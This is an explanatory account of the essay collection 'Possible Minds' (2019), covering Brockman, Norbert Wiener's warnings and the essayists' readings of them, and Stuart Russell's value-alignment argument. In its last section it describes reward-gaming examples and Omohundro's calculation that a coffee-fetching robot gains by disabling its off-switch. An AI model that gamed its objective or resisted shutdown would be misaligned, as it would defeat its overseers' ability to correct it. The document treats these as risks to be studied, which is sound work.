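# Possible Minds (2019): twenty-five essays on the future of artificial intelligence

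## The book, its editor and its twenty-five authors

*Possible Minds: Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI* is a collection of essays on artificial intelligence and how it may affect human life. The American literary agent John Brockman edited it, and Penguin Press published it on 19 February 2019. It is 320 pages long (Penguin, *Possible Minds*, 2019). Most of the authors are scientists. The project started from an older book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The essays range from a warning that AI will probably kill everyone to an argument that such fears rest on a misunderstanding of intelligence.

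The twenty-five chapters fill 284 pages, an average of about eleven each, though Stephen Wolfram's closing essay takes nearly twenty. These figures come from the printed contents pages, which the Czech book catalogue obalkyknih.cz reproduces. Brockman introduces each essay with a brief portrait of its author, part memoir and part summary.

A complete draft of the book is also public. The US House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Additional Epstein Estate Documents* (2025) records the release in November 2025 of 20,000 pages from the estate of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The draft was among the papers the committee made public that month. A searchable copy, Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025), has 283 pages and bears the book's earlier title. The site summarizes it as a philosophical and historical overview of AI with no concrete allegations.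 The account of the essays below relies on this draft where the published text was not at hand, and the printed wording may differ.

The differences between the draft and a published text are small where the two overlap. In 2019 the Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* ran an adaptation of Brockman's introduction, which Edge's *Special Events* (2019) reprints in English. Whole paragraphs match the draft almost word for word, but the adaptation dates a series of dinners to 1965 instead of 1966 and gives the largest of three technology founders' fortunes as $150 billion instead of $130 billion.

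### Brockman and Edge

Brockman, born in 1941, came to science through the New York art world. After a business degree at Columbia, he managed a programme of multimedia performances at the Film-Makers' Cinémathèque. In the mid-1960s the composer John Cage invited him to dinners that served as a running seminar on media, music and philosophy. At one of them Cage gave him Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), the founding text of the science of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Around the same time, some of Wiener's old colleagues asked Brockman to bring a group of artists to Cambridge, Massachusetts. By his account the meeting was a failure, but he writes that he "fell in love" when the hosts took their guests to see a computer, which stood in a cold, glass-walled room where technicians in scarves and gloves fed it punch cards.

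Brockman became an agent more or less by accident. In 1973 he arrived at a conference in Big Sur, California, and found he was replacing the keynote speaker, the physicist Richard Feynman, who was in hospital. Several of the other participants had written bestsellers, and none of them had an agent. Brockman took on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and the researcher John Lilly and sold their books quickly for large sums. According to his biography on Edge, he founded the agency Brockman, Inc. that same year.

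Edge grew out of Brockman's second habit, bringing clever people together. In 1981 he started the Reality Club, whose early meetings took place in the board room of the New York Academy of Sciences, and in 1996 he moved it online as Edge.org, which he calls an online salon. For years Edge sent its members a single question each January and published their answers. The journalist Mejias (2014), in *The World Mind That Came In From The Counter Culture*, noted that quite a few of the people who wrote for Edge were also Brockman's clients, so the circle behind *Possible Minds* had a commercial side. Naughton (2012), in *The Man Who Runs The World's Smartest Website*, thought the word "agent" far too small for Brockman, and compared it to calling the painter David Hockney a photographer.

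He had also seen an AI boom fail. In 1983 he sat in on a New York meeting between leading American researchers, including the AI founders Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, and the head of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build a new kind of massively parallel computer. The Americans took the Japanese challenge very seriously, but it came to nothing. In his introduction, Brockman describes the episode as one of several periods of enthusiasm that he shared with the pioneers and then saw end.

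### From *Deep Thinking* to *Possible Minds*

Brockman first read *The Human Use of Human Beings* in the spring of 2016, although he already had a first edition on his shelf next to *Cybernetics*. He was shocked by how much of the present Wiener had foreseen. That September he gathered some of the future contributors at the Mayflower Grace Hotel in Washington, Connecticut. As they talked, he was struck by how much the excitement and fear around AI resembled the way cybernetics had spread through the culture of the 1960s.

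Dinners and discussions followed in London and in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The London public event was part of a free twelve-hour marathon of talks and performances that the Serpentine, a London art gallery, organised at City Hall on 7 October 2017. The programme in Serpentine Galleries' *GUEST, GHOST, HOST* (2017) ranges from a guided meditation with crystal singing bowls to a panel with the computer scientist Andrew Blake, the biologist Venki Ramakrishnan and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Brockman and Hans Ulrich Obrist, the Serpentine's artistic director, moderated the panel.

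Edge thanks fifty-two people, including all twenty-five authors, for joining the meetings, dinners and events of these two years. The list also includes some people who did not write for the book, among them Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind; the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) had done much to spread worry about AI; and the rock singer Chrissie Hynde.

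The project was called *Deep Thinking* until late in production. The draft opens with a publisher's information sheet that gives the final publication date but still has the old title. The draft's introduction refers to "the late Stephen Hawking", who died in March 2018, and puts 1950 sixty-eight years in the past, so it dates from 2018. The new title was in use by that autumn. Edge lists a "Possible Minds Conference" at Morris, Connecticut, on 8 and 9 September 2018, where eleven of the book's authors spoke alongside four guests: the novelist Ian McEwan, the philosopher David Chalmers, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Penguin kept its description of the book and replaced the title in it. The title may have been changed because the chess champion Garry Kasparov had published his own book about computers called *Deep Thinking* in 2017.

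### The brief and the people who answered it

Brockman let each author decide whether to mention Wiener. Some wrote entirely about him, while others made little use of him. The table of contents introduces the essays with one-line extracts, only three of which mention him.

Brockman asked the contributors to consider two short texts. One was "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird", a poem by Wallace Stevens in thirteen brief sections, each of which includes a blackbird. Stevens said he meant it as a collection of sensations, and Brockman offered it as an exercise in perspective. The other was the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man feels a different part of the elephant and describes a different animal. On this view, AI is too large for anyone to see from one place. A review by Morris, also titled *Possible Minds*, confirms that both texts appear in the printed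 introduction. Brockman says there that he wanted "a mosaic of views", and that his contributors would challenge the prevailing story about digital AI.

The parable of the blind men and the elephant fits some of the book better than the rest. Each blind man is right about the part he touches and wrong only in taking it for the whole. An essay on how artists use AI and an essay on whether algorithms make courts more objective can both be right in this way, because they cover different parts of the subject. But Tallinn and the psychologist Steven Pinker disagree about the same part. In the extracts on Edge's page for *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019), Tallinn warns of "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone", and Pinker replies, in effect, that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless megalomaniacs". More perspectives will not settle this disagreement, and one of the two arguments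 must be weaker than its author thinks.

The authors can be grouped roughly by field. Judea Pearl, Stuart Russell, Rodney Brooks, Anca Dragan and Danny Hillis are computer scientists or roboticists. Close to this group are Alex "Sandy" Pentland, who studies human behaviour through data, and three founders of technology companies: Wolfram, Tallinn (a co-developer of Skype) and Chris Anderson, a drone maker and former editor of *Wired*. Seth Lloyd, Max Tegmark, David Deutsch, Neil Gershenfeld and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek are physicists. Pinker, Alison Gopnik and Tom Griffiths study the human mind as psychologists, and Daniel Dennett as a philosopher. George Church is a geneticist, and Ramakrishnan, another Nobel laureate, is a molecular biologist. George Dyson, Peter Galison and David Kaiser are historians of science, Caroline Jones is a historian of art, and Obrist is a curator.

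The publisher marketed the book on its contributors' disagreement about AI. Penguin's page for the paperback, *Possible Minds* (2020), lists Russell, Tallinn and Tegmark among those "deeply concerned" about AI, including its danger to human existence, and describes Brooks, Dennett and Pinker as having "a very different view". This description is accurate but incomplete, because Brooks and Dennett have serious worries of their own.

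### AI in early 2019

The technique that had brought AI back into the news was deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights and passes the result on. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this millions of times. The network can learn to tell a cat from a dog this way without anyone writing rules for it. The weights come to encode whatever distinctions reduce the error on the examples, which is also why people find it hard to say afterwards how the network reached its answer.

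By the time the book came out, deep learning had produced a few famous successes. Networks could sort photographs into a thousand categories with fewer errors than a human tester. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Machine translation and speech recognition had improved a great deal. Yet phone voice assistants managed little beyond short commands, and no chatbot in wide use could hold a general conversation. In his portrait of Lloyd, Brockman repeats with approval the observation that robots still could not tie their own shoes. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued a passage of text in fluent but wandering prose, on 14 February 2019, five days before Penguin published the book, and released ChatGPT more than three years later.

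By late 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest models work as agents, often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also settled long-standing problems in mathematics, including a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate in Brockman's circle, could not attend the September 2018 conference but contributed a comment, which Edge published. He was puzzled to find so many statements about what AI "is" and "cannot do" when the new AI was less than ten years old, and thought them "dated almost before they are uttered". He argued that such statements are trivial if they describe the present and undefended if they describe the next thirty years. He recalled a teacher in the 1950s who said that computers would never understand language, then immediately explained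 that by "never" he meant at least fifty years. Kahneman also warned debunkers that an earlier collapse in enthusiasm for AI had followed a proof that single-layer neural networks could not do certain things, but the deep networks of 2019 had many layers.

His complaint is a useful guide to reading the essays now. An author who described the failings of the systems of 2019 may have been right and still have told us little about those of 2026. If an author made the larger claim that machines of a certain kind must always fail, or must become dangerous, the reasons for it matter more than the date.

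### Some terms

All AI in 2019 was narrow AI, which *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue* (Selinger, 2019) explains as AI that does well at discrete tasks. AlphaGo, for example, could not play chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds people across the abilities that matter for getting things done. Someone can expect AGI and still doubt that superintelligence will follow, and several disputes in the book depend on whether it will. The authors don't all use these terms in the same way. Hillis, for instance, calls nation states and corporations "hybrid superintelligences" because they are made of people and machines together and pursue goals of their own.

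An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control of its future. This includes a danger that would leave people living comfortably but never again able to decide anything important.

Value alignment is the task of making a machine's objective match what people want. It is difficult because people often cannot state what they want, and their behaviour is an unreliable guide to it. Griffiths gave an example at the September 2018 conference. Suppose a superintelligent system tries to work out what people want by watching them, much as we might watch a pet, and observes that they have not discovered a cure for cancer. If it assumes that people generally achieve what they care about, it will conclude that they do not care about cancer very much. To avoid this mistake, it needs some understanding of how limited human minds are, so that it can distinguish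 what people do not want from what they have not been able to do.

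## Norbert Wiener's warnings and how the essayists read them

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) took his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919. He formed the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for helmsman. The field's central idea is feedback, in which a system corrects its behaviour by comparing the result with a goal. Wiener eventually warned about people who would use machines to rule others and, separately, about machines that learn and then choose differently from their makers. The essayists who discuss him tend to favour one warning and neglect the other.

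### Feedback and the anti-aircraft gun

During the Second World War, Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes many seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so the gunner has to aim at where the plane will be when the shell arrives. Wiener's method forecasts that position as a weighted sum of the plane's recorded past positions, with the weights chosen to minimize the average squared error. It works partly because a heavy aircraft cannot turn instantly and partly because pilots have habits. In the draft of his essay posted on Epstein Exposed, the physicist Seth Lloyd notes that Wiener concluded from this work that a machine can predict what a person will do.

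Feedback controls the gun's movement. A motor swings the barrel towards the forecast direction while a sensor measures where the barrel points. The control circuit subtracts one angle from the other and drives the motor in proportion to the difference. If cold weather thickens the grease, the barrel lags, the difference stays large and the motor keeps pushing, so the circuit compensates for the grease without measuring it. The correction has to suit the delay. A circuit that pushes too hard, or acts on old readings, sends the barrel past its target and back again, and the swings may never die down.

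The war also turned Wiener against military work. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter to a researcher at an aircraft company who had asked for one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused because he thought guided missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately".

### The book and its two editions

*The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) explained to general readers how the ideas in the heavily mathematical *Cybernetics* (1948) applied to society. Wiener started from the physical principle that isolated systems drift towards disorder, which physicists measure as entropy. Living things and some machines hold off this drift locally by taking in information and correcting themselves, and he thought that societies do too. Their laws, newspapers and public arguments carry news of what is going wrong to people who can do something about it. A society where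 all orders come from above and no reports return has cut off its own feedback and treats its members as parts of a machine. Wiener called his first edition a protest against this "inhuman use of human beings".

Wiener also expected automation to do economic harm. He argued that an automatic machine is the equivalent of a slave, and that workers who compete with slave labour have to accept its conditions.

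The 1950 edition ended with a chapter called "Voices of Rigidity", in which Wiener attacked the Catholic Church, the Communist Party and the United States of the early Cold War. In its angry closing pages, which the physicist and historian Steve Heims appended to a 1989 reprint of the book, Wiener compared the FBI, "in its new role of political censor", with the Soviet secret police. He described teachers' loyalty oaths and congressional committees as a new inquisition, run by people who had copied their enemies' methods and had no faith of their own.

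Wiener cut most of this from the second edition of 1954, but kept a comparison of the Church with the Communists and one line that sets Senator Joseph McCarthy beside Stalin's police chief Beria. He also cut passages on the exhaustion of natural resources, a possible energy crisis and traces of carcinogens in synthetic food. The new preface gave the book a more philosophical theme, the place of chance in modern physics.

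Brockman says that Wiener softened the book under pressure from his peers. Heims instead points out that 1954 was the year of the hearings that branded the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a security risk, and he finds it unsurprising that a publisher would want less about the misuse of technology for profit. He adds that Wiener was busy with a lecture tour of India, an autobiography and research on brain waves, and took little interest in revising an old book. Neither man cites a letter or other record that would settle the matter. But the revision softened Wiener's politics more than his account of machines, and the milder edition keeps both of his warnings about machines.

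### The ruler and the genie

Both warnings come in a chapter that begins with hearing aids and chess. Wiener apologised for discussing chess and admitted to some "ostentatious narcissism" in designing a chess machine. He included it because Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had suggested that such a machine might be the first step towards one that evaluates military situations.

The French Dominican friar Père Dubarle had already taken the idea further in his review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would collect data on production, markets and public opinion and work out the most favourable policy. It would make the state the best-informed player in every human game. Dubarle thought the results would be stable only if a skilled player exploited an ignorant public or the public willingly handed its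 decisions to a privileged few.

Wiener replied that this machine was too crude to take control of humanity by itself and could not yet cope with the variety of human behaviour. He feared that some group of people would use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to increase its control over everyone else. He feared equally that leaders might govern without the machine, by methods as indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing this, through machine-like groups of men who made policy by applying game theory. For him, a bureau, an army or a corporation could be a machine of flesh and blood, with people as its "cogs and levers and rods".

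A few pages later, Wiener used two old stories to warn about learning machines. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. A machine that can learn is more like the genie that a fisherman lets out of a bottle. Wiener warned that nothing obliges such a machine to decide as we would have, or even in ways we could accept.

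Wiener gave this a technical basis in his remarks on chess. He distinguished constraints, which a designer fixes, from preferences, which experience can change. If the designer leaves the rules of chess out of the constraints, a learning machine "may change without notice" into one that does something else entirely. He also observed that badly chosen opponents could ruin a good learning machine, as bad riders ruin a horse.

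### From checkers to *God and Golem*

In 1950 learning machines were mostly a prospect. By the end of the decade Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts), and Wiener made it the centre of a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* published the text the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener credited IBM but did not name Samuel.

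The program gives every legal move a score and plays the move with the highest one. The score adds up features of the resulting position, such as command of the board (C), mobility (M) and number of pieces (N), each multiplied by its own weight. Wiener later used the weights 9, 4 and 4 as an illustration. If one move leads to C = 1, M = 2 and N = 2, and another to C = 2, M = 1 and N = 0, the first scores 9 + 8 + 8 = 25 and the second 18 + 4 + 0 = 22, so the program plays the first. From time to time it stops playing and looks back over past games for the weights that would best have separated wins from losses. If these turn out to be 10, 3 and 2, the scores become 20 and 23, and the program now plays the second move without anyone having instructed it to change.

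After ten to twenty hours of this, Wiener reported, such programs could beat the people who had written them. He used the result to argue against the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and so must always remain under control. He argued that a designer may eventually be able to understand any part of a machine's behaviour, but possibly too late. This is the gun barrel problem on a larger scale, because human control is also a feedback process and fails if the information comes after the damage. Wiener compared us to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their limbs.

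Wiener warned that the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also warned that a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch a nuclear attack may win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules for victory leave survival out. No one could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would wipe out humanity. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast for us to step in, we had better be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we truly want.

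Wiener also compared the problem to slavery. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome must have ended up directing their less intelligent masters.

In 1964, the year he died, Wiener returned to these themes in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion. He was careful about Samuel's checkers program, which had beaten Samuel consistently for a considerable period until Samuel, who was not an expert at first, practised and beat it. In the earlier book, Wiener had described machines without learning as taking orders literally, but he now expected the "magic" of learning devices to be just as literal. A machine that learns to win will not take into account anything outside its definition of winning.

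Wiener's preferred remedy was to keep people inside the feedback loop. We usually get what we want because we check our progress and turn back when it goes wrong, and we can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He had little faith in failsafe devices because they work well only against dangers somebody has already understood. No one could write down the rules for a good translation, so he suggested that an expert translator criticise a translation machine's work and teach it through exercises. Companies now train language models partly on human ratings for much the same reason.

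The ruler reappears in this book as the "gadget worshiper," who is delighted to find a subordinate that never talks back. Wiener thought such people also liked machines because they could blame a device for a terrible decision.

Two years after Wiener's paper, Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments he prepared for Pesi Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. He much preferred a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener had found no great harm in computers and attributed their dangers to human stupidity. Samuel recognized that this conclusion depended on a belief that computers would always be far inferior to the brain in size and complexity. He listed the advances that had narrowed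 the gap and conceded that they would have made Wiener more anxious, but declared the earlier conclusion "still valid" without giving a new reason for it. The absence of a disaster by 1981 is weak evidence against Wiener, since few machines then learned anything or had the power to act on what they learned.

### Why Brockman went back to Wiener

Brockman read *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 2016 and thought the worst of the users Wiener had warned about had arrived. In the draft of his introduction on Epstein Exposed, he repeats a plea from the book's first edition that people stop kissing the whip that lashes them, and says the dominant technology companies now hold the whip. He then asks whether humanity could control an AI that improves itself without supervision, and presents this too as one of Wiener's concerns. These worries differ because a company can abuse its power while still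 controlling its machines, but the makers of a runaway AI have lost control. Brockman moves from one to the other within a paragraph, which blurs Wiener's distinction between the ruler and the genie.

Others in his circle had their own reasons for rereading Wiener. Stewart Brand, the editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, believed that rereading pioneers encourages people to think in decades and centuries. The computer designer Danny Hillis wanted AI researchers to see that they were following a map Wiener had drawn. Freeman Dyson, who had known Wiener, thought he had got almost everything right.

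Brockman's explanation for why the field is called "artificial intelligence" and not "cybernetics" is partly personal. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disliked Wiener, refused to use his word and coined the new term instead. Brockman adds that Wiener's book annoyed colleagues such as John von Neumann and Claude Shannon, who wanted to see the new technologies commercialised. The computer scientist Judea Pearl told Brockman that Wiener thought in terms of feedback circuits and continuously varying signals, while the young researchers of the 1960s wanted to talk about programs, codes and memory. Brockman also says that mind and thinking were missing from Wiener's vision.

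Pearl's account explains more than McCarthy's dislike, which might be why the field lost its name but could hardly have made a generation of programmers lose interest in circuits. Brockman also argues that cybernetics never disappeared, because other fields absorbed it so completely that it no longer needed a name. Heims agrees, and traces its concepts in cell biology, psychiatry, ecology and economics.

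### What Lloyd and Kaiser think he missed

Lloyd (2019) opens the collection with *Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever*, in which he calls Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". He credits Wiener with seeing that organisms, brains and societies all depend on exchanges of information, and with bringing Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to MIT, whose work on artificial neural networks eventually led to deep learning.

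The errors by Wiener that Lloyd lists, in the draft on Epstein Exposed, are mostly about computers. Wiener expected their price to fall only from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of thousands. In 1948 he imagined chess programs that would look only two or three moves ahead. He thought artificial limbs wired to the nerves were close, but seventy years later they are still at an early stage. He was also so absorbed in control from above that he did not foresee how much innovation would come from below. Lloyd concludes that we should be wary of technological predictions in general, including those about superintelligence.

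The charge about computers is fair. As late as 1964 Wiener calculated that a machine equivalent to the brain would fill a sphere about thirty feet across, and guessed that in practice it would need an office building. The chess example is less fair. By 1954 he was ready to accept Shannon's view that a machine might reach "a high amateur level", or even play like a master. In 1960 he passed on his friends' estimate that master-level chess was ten to twenty-five years away. The machine Belle earned the title of master in the United States in 1983, twenty-three years later.

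Lloyd makes a more serious mistake about the warnings when he says that Wiener expected people would soon hand control of society to an artificial intelligence, which would then do terrible damage. In the 1954 text, Wiener writes almost the opposite: the governing machine is "not frightening because of any danger that it may achieve autonomous control". Lloyd treats the genie as a forecast for the 1950s and so attributes to Wiener a failed prediction he did not make, which makes it easier to discount similar warnings now.

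David Kaiser, a physicist and historian of science at MIT, finds the weakness in Wiener's idea of information. According to the summary of his essay in Epstein Exposed's copy, many of Wiener's central arguments are closer to the nineteenth century than to the twenty-first, because Wiener seems not to have fully accepted Shannon's definition. Shannon measured information by the uncertainty that a message removes. If a source sends messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, each message carries on average H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. One of eight equally likely messages carries three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. This measure does not depend on what the messages mean.

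Wiener's writing largely supports Kaiser's reading. The preface to the 1954 edition begins with Ludwig Boltzmann and Willard Gibbs, who brought statistics into nineteenth-century physics, and Wiener treats information in the book above all as the order that holds off decay. In *God and Golem* he still defines a message as a sequence of quantities, such as voltages, that may vary continuously. But that definition leaves out meaning, as Shannon's does, so Wiener could set meaning aside when he was doing engineering and bring it back when he wrote about people.

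This does not seem to damage either warning. A ruler with a governing machine is dangerous however one measures information. The monkey's paw fails because it follows the words of a wish rather than what the father meant by them. Counting bits cannot capture that failure, so here Wiener needed the older and vaguer idea of information.

### Russell, Dennett, Brooks and Pinker

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the most direct use of Wiener. He correctly reports that Wiener thought the machines of the near future would be too limited to take control, and that the danger in that period came from human elites. Russell then sets the elites aside and builds on the genie and the 1960 paper, from which he takes his title, "The Purpose Put Into the Machine". He thinks the existential risk from superintelligence comes from a badly chosen purpose, and he proposes machines that remain uncertain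 about what people want.

Russell simplifies Wiener when he quotes him. Wiener wrote "Woe to us if we let it decide our conduct" about the machine that cannot learn. Russell replaces "it" with "the machine" in brackets, which extends the sentence to every machine. *God and Golem* would justify the extension, but the earlier book does not. Russell also shortens Wiener's sentence about purposes, cutting the explanation that we cannot interfere because the action is too fast and we lack the data. He then adds a further danger, taken from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that a superintelligence would have a motive to disable its off-switch. Wiener's bottle factory has no such motive, and the problem there is that the owner looked at the accounts too late. The argument that a machine would resist being switched off is therefore a later addition, which needs its own defence and gets no support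 from Wiener's reputation.

Daniel Dennett and Rodney Brooks focus more on Wiener's warning about the ruler. Dennett first read Wiener's book as a young man. Rereading it more than sixty years later, he decided that Wiener had seen further than Alan Turing, because Turing foresaw machines that would imitate people and Wiener also saw that they would change people in the process. This reading is fair, since Wiener feared that citizens would become cogs. Dennett advises building intelligent tools and not artificial conscious agents, which addresses the genie more than the ruler, because the ruler wants tools. Brooks, a roboticist, believes that the present is more complex than Wiener foresaw and may be worse than anything he feared. Wiener usually imagined a person controlling the machines, though his remarks on corporations as machines allow for harm that nobody planned.

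Steven Pinker's reading of Wiener is the most generous and the least anxious. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argues that two moral themes in Wiener's book are "in tension": the defence of an open society, in which information from citizens affects how they are governed, and the dread of runaway technology. Pinker thinks anyone who believes in the open society has less reason for this dread, because a society with good feedback can adapt its laws and habits to new machines. He supports this with the safety record of rich countries, where engineers and governments used accident statistics to cut deaths in industry, transport and the home by more than 95 per cent from their peaks.

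Pinker is right that the open society matters to Wiener, and Russell says little about it. Pinker's evidence from the text is weaker. He ends with Wiener's remark that the danger comes "from what man makes of" the machine, and takes it as a sign of confidence in human ideas. But in the rest of that sentence, Wiener says he is underlining the warning of the novelist Samuel Butler, who imagined machines conquering mankind with men as their "subordinate organs". Wiener brings in the monkey's paw and the genie within the next three pages, and closes the chapter with the words "The hour is very late". He did not grow more confident with time. In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, he describes the social dangers of automation as having "risen well above the horizon".

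The tension also looks smaller given the society Wiener was writing in. He defended open institutions because he believed his country was closing them, and he did not count on them surviving until the machines arrived. American institutions did recover from McCarthyism, which supports Pinker. But the argument from accident statistics works because each accident is small enough to survive and common enough to learn from, and Wiener's arguments of 1960 and 1964 concern cases where one or both of these conditions fail. Pinker would have to show that advanced AI is more like a factory press than a nuclear war. He tries to elsewhere in the essay, with arguments about intelligence that draw little on Wiener.

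### How far Wiener joins the essays

Three of the essays have titles that play on Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*: Rodney Brooks's "The Inhuman Mess Our Machines Have Gotten Us Into", Tom Griffiths's "The Artificial Use of Human Beings" and Caroline Jones's "The Artistic Use of Cybernetic Beings". Some contributors use Wiener to introduce a subject they would have written about anyway.

Lloyd, Russell, Dennett, Brooks and Pinker all argue about a few pages of one chapter by Wiener, and comparing their essays with it shows where they are responding to different dangers. If the main danger is the ruler, who uses machines to control people, the remedies are political: laws, a free press, and limits on what a company or government may do with its machines. A perfectly obedient machine would make this danger worse. Good laws will not be enough if the main danger is the genie, a machine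 that carries out its instructions too literally, because even a well-meaning owner may be unable to say what it should do or to stop it in time. Pinker's case for open institutions addresses the ruler, so he needs separate arguments to dismiss the genie. Russell's proposal addresses the genie, but even if it works, someone still has to decide whose preferences the machine will serve.

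## Stuart Russell on machines given the wrong purpose

Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote AI's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. In "The Purpose Put Into the Machine" he argues that AI researchers have been building the wrong kind of machine, and proposes one that serves people's preferences without being certain what those preferences are. Among the book's other contributors, the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan helped write the main papers on this programme, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths studies the models of human behaviour that it needs. The core of the proposal is mathematical, so readers can check its claims and the conditions under which they hold.

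### From objectives to off-switches

Russell begins with how AI researchers define success. In the 1960s and 1970s, most of them equated intelligence with logical reasoning that produces a plan for reaching a goal. They later settled on the rational agent, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses the action with the highest expected utility (the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability). On either view, someone outside the machine supplies the objective. A passenger gives a self-driving car its destination, and engineers design its steering to avoid pedestrians. Russell notes in the draft on Epstein Exposed that no such car knows that pedestrians mind being hit.

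People state objectives badly. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did, including his food. Russell imagines a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible that experiments on the whole human population, and another that makes the oceans less acidic but consumes the oxygen in the atmosphere. Dragan's "Putting the Human into the AI Equation" gives examples closer to actual AI research. A program that earned points in a racing game found a loophole that gave it unlimited points without winning. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a vacuuming robot that earns its reward by sucking in dust, so its best strategy is to dump the dust out and suck it in again.

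Russell explains the disasters by a general property of optimisation, which is that a system may push whatever its objective omits to an extreme. Suppose a machine can divide 100 units of some resource between its task and everything else people care about. If its score counts only the task, it scores highest by using all 100 units on the task and leaving none for anything else. The argument concerns machines with wide powers whose objectives draw on things people also need. A machine gains nothing by disturbing things that do not compete with its task, and a weak machine cannot disturb them much.

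Russell's main present-day example is the software that selects what people see on social media. Its objective is usually to get clicks, and predictable people provide more of them, so the software can do well by making its users more predictable. In October 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he blamed such software for "disastrous consequences for democratic systems". In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because users, politicians and newspapers also change what people believe.

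The last step of the argument is the motive to disable an off-switch, which Russell takes from Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully, and described drives to protect itself and acquire resources. These are instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help with almost any other goal. Russell's example, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. If the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, it expects to score 0.95 by leaving the switch alone. If it can disable the switch and lose only 0.01 from its score, it expects 0.99. Disabling the switch is therefore better, although the robot scores nothing for survival itself.

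Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, objected that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell agrees that AIs need not have this instinct, but the coffee robot can have a reason to disable its switch without it. However, if disabling the switch lowered the robot's expected score by 0.1, perhaps because people would notice and stop it, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. The calculation also applies only to a system that includes its own switch in its plans and chooses by expected score. Omohundro's argument therefore establishes an incentive for self-preservation under certain conditions. Russell goes further in the essay and writes that a superintelligent machine will act on that incentive.

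### Reasons not to worry

Russell lists the common objections, most of them from other AI researchers, and thinks they all fail. One is that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine will have thought of that, and compares the idea to beating AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". The comparison works for a machine that can outplay people in the real world as AlphaGo does on the board. It is of little use for weaker machines, which their owners can switch off, so it doesn't show how long people will keep that ability.

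Others have said that machines of human or superhuman ability are impossible. A 2016 report by AI100, a long-term study based at Stanford University, stated that superhuman robots are probably not even possible. Russell found this a strange claim from AI researchers, who had spent decades defending their field against philosophers who said the same. He compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff at full speed and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. He also recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Rutherford's mistake does not show that every such denial is wrong, but it is enough to support Russell's argument that humanity should not stake its safety on one.

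Andrew Ng, another leading AI researcher, objected that it is too soon to worry and compared doing so to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait forty-nine years before acting. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

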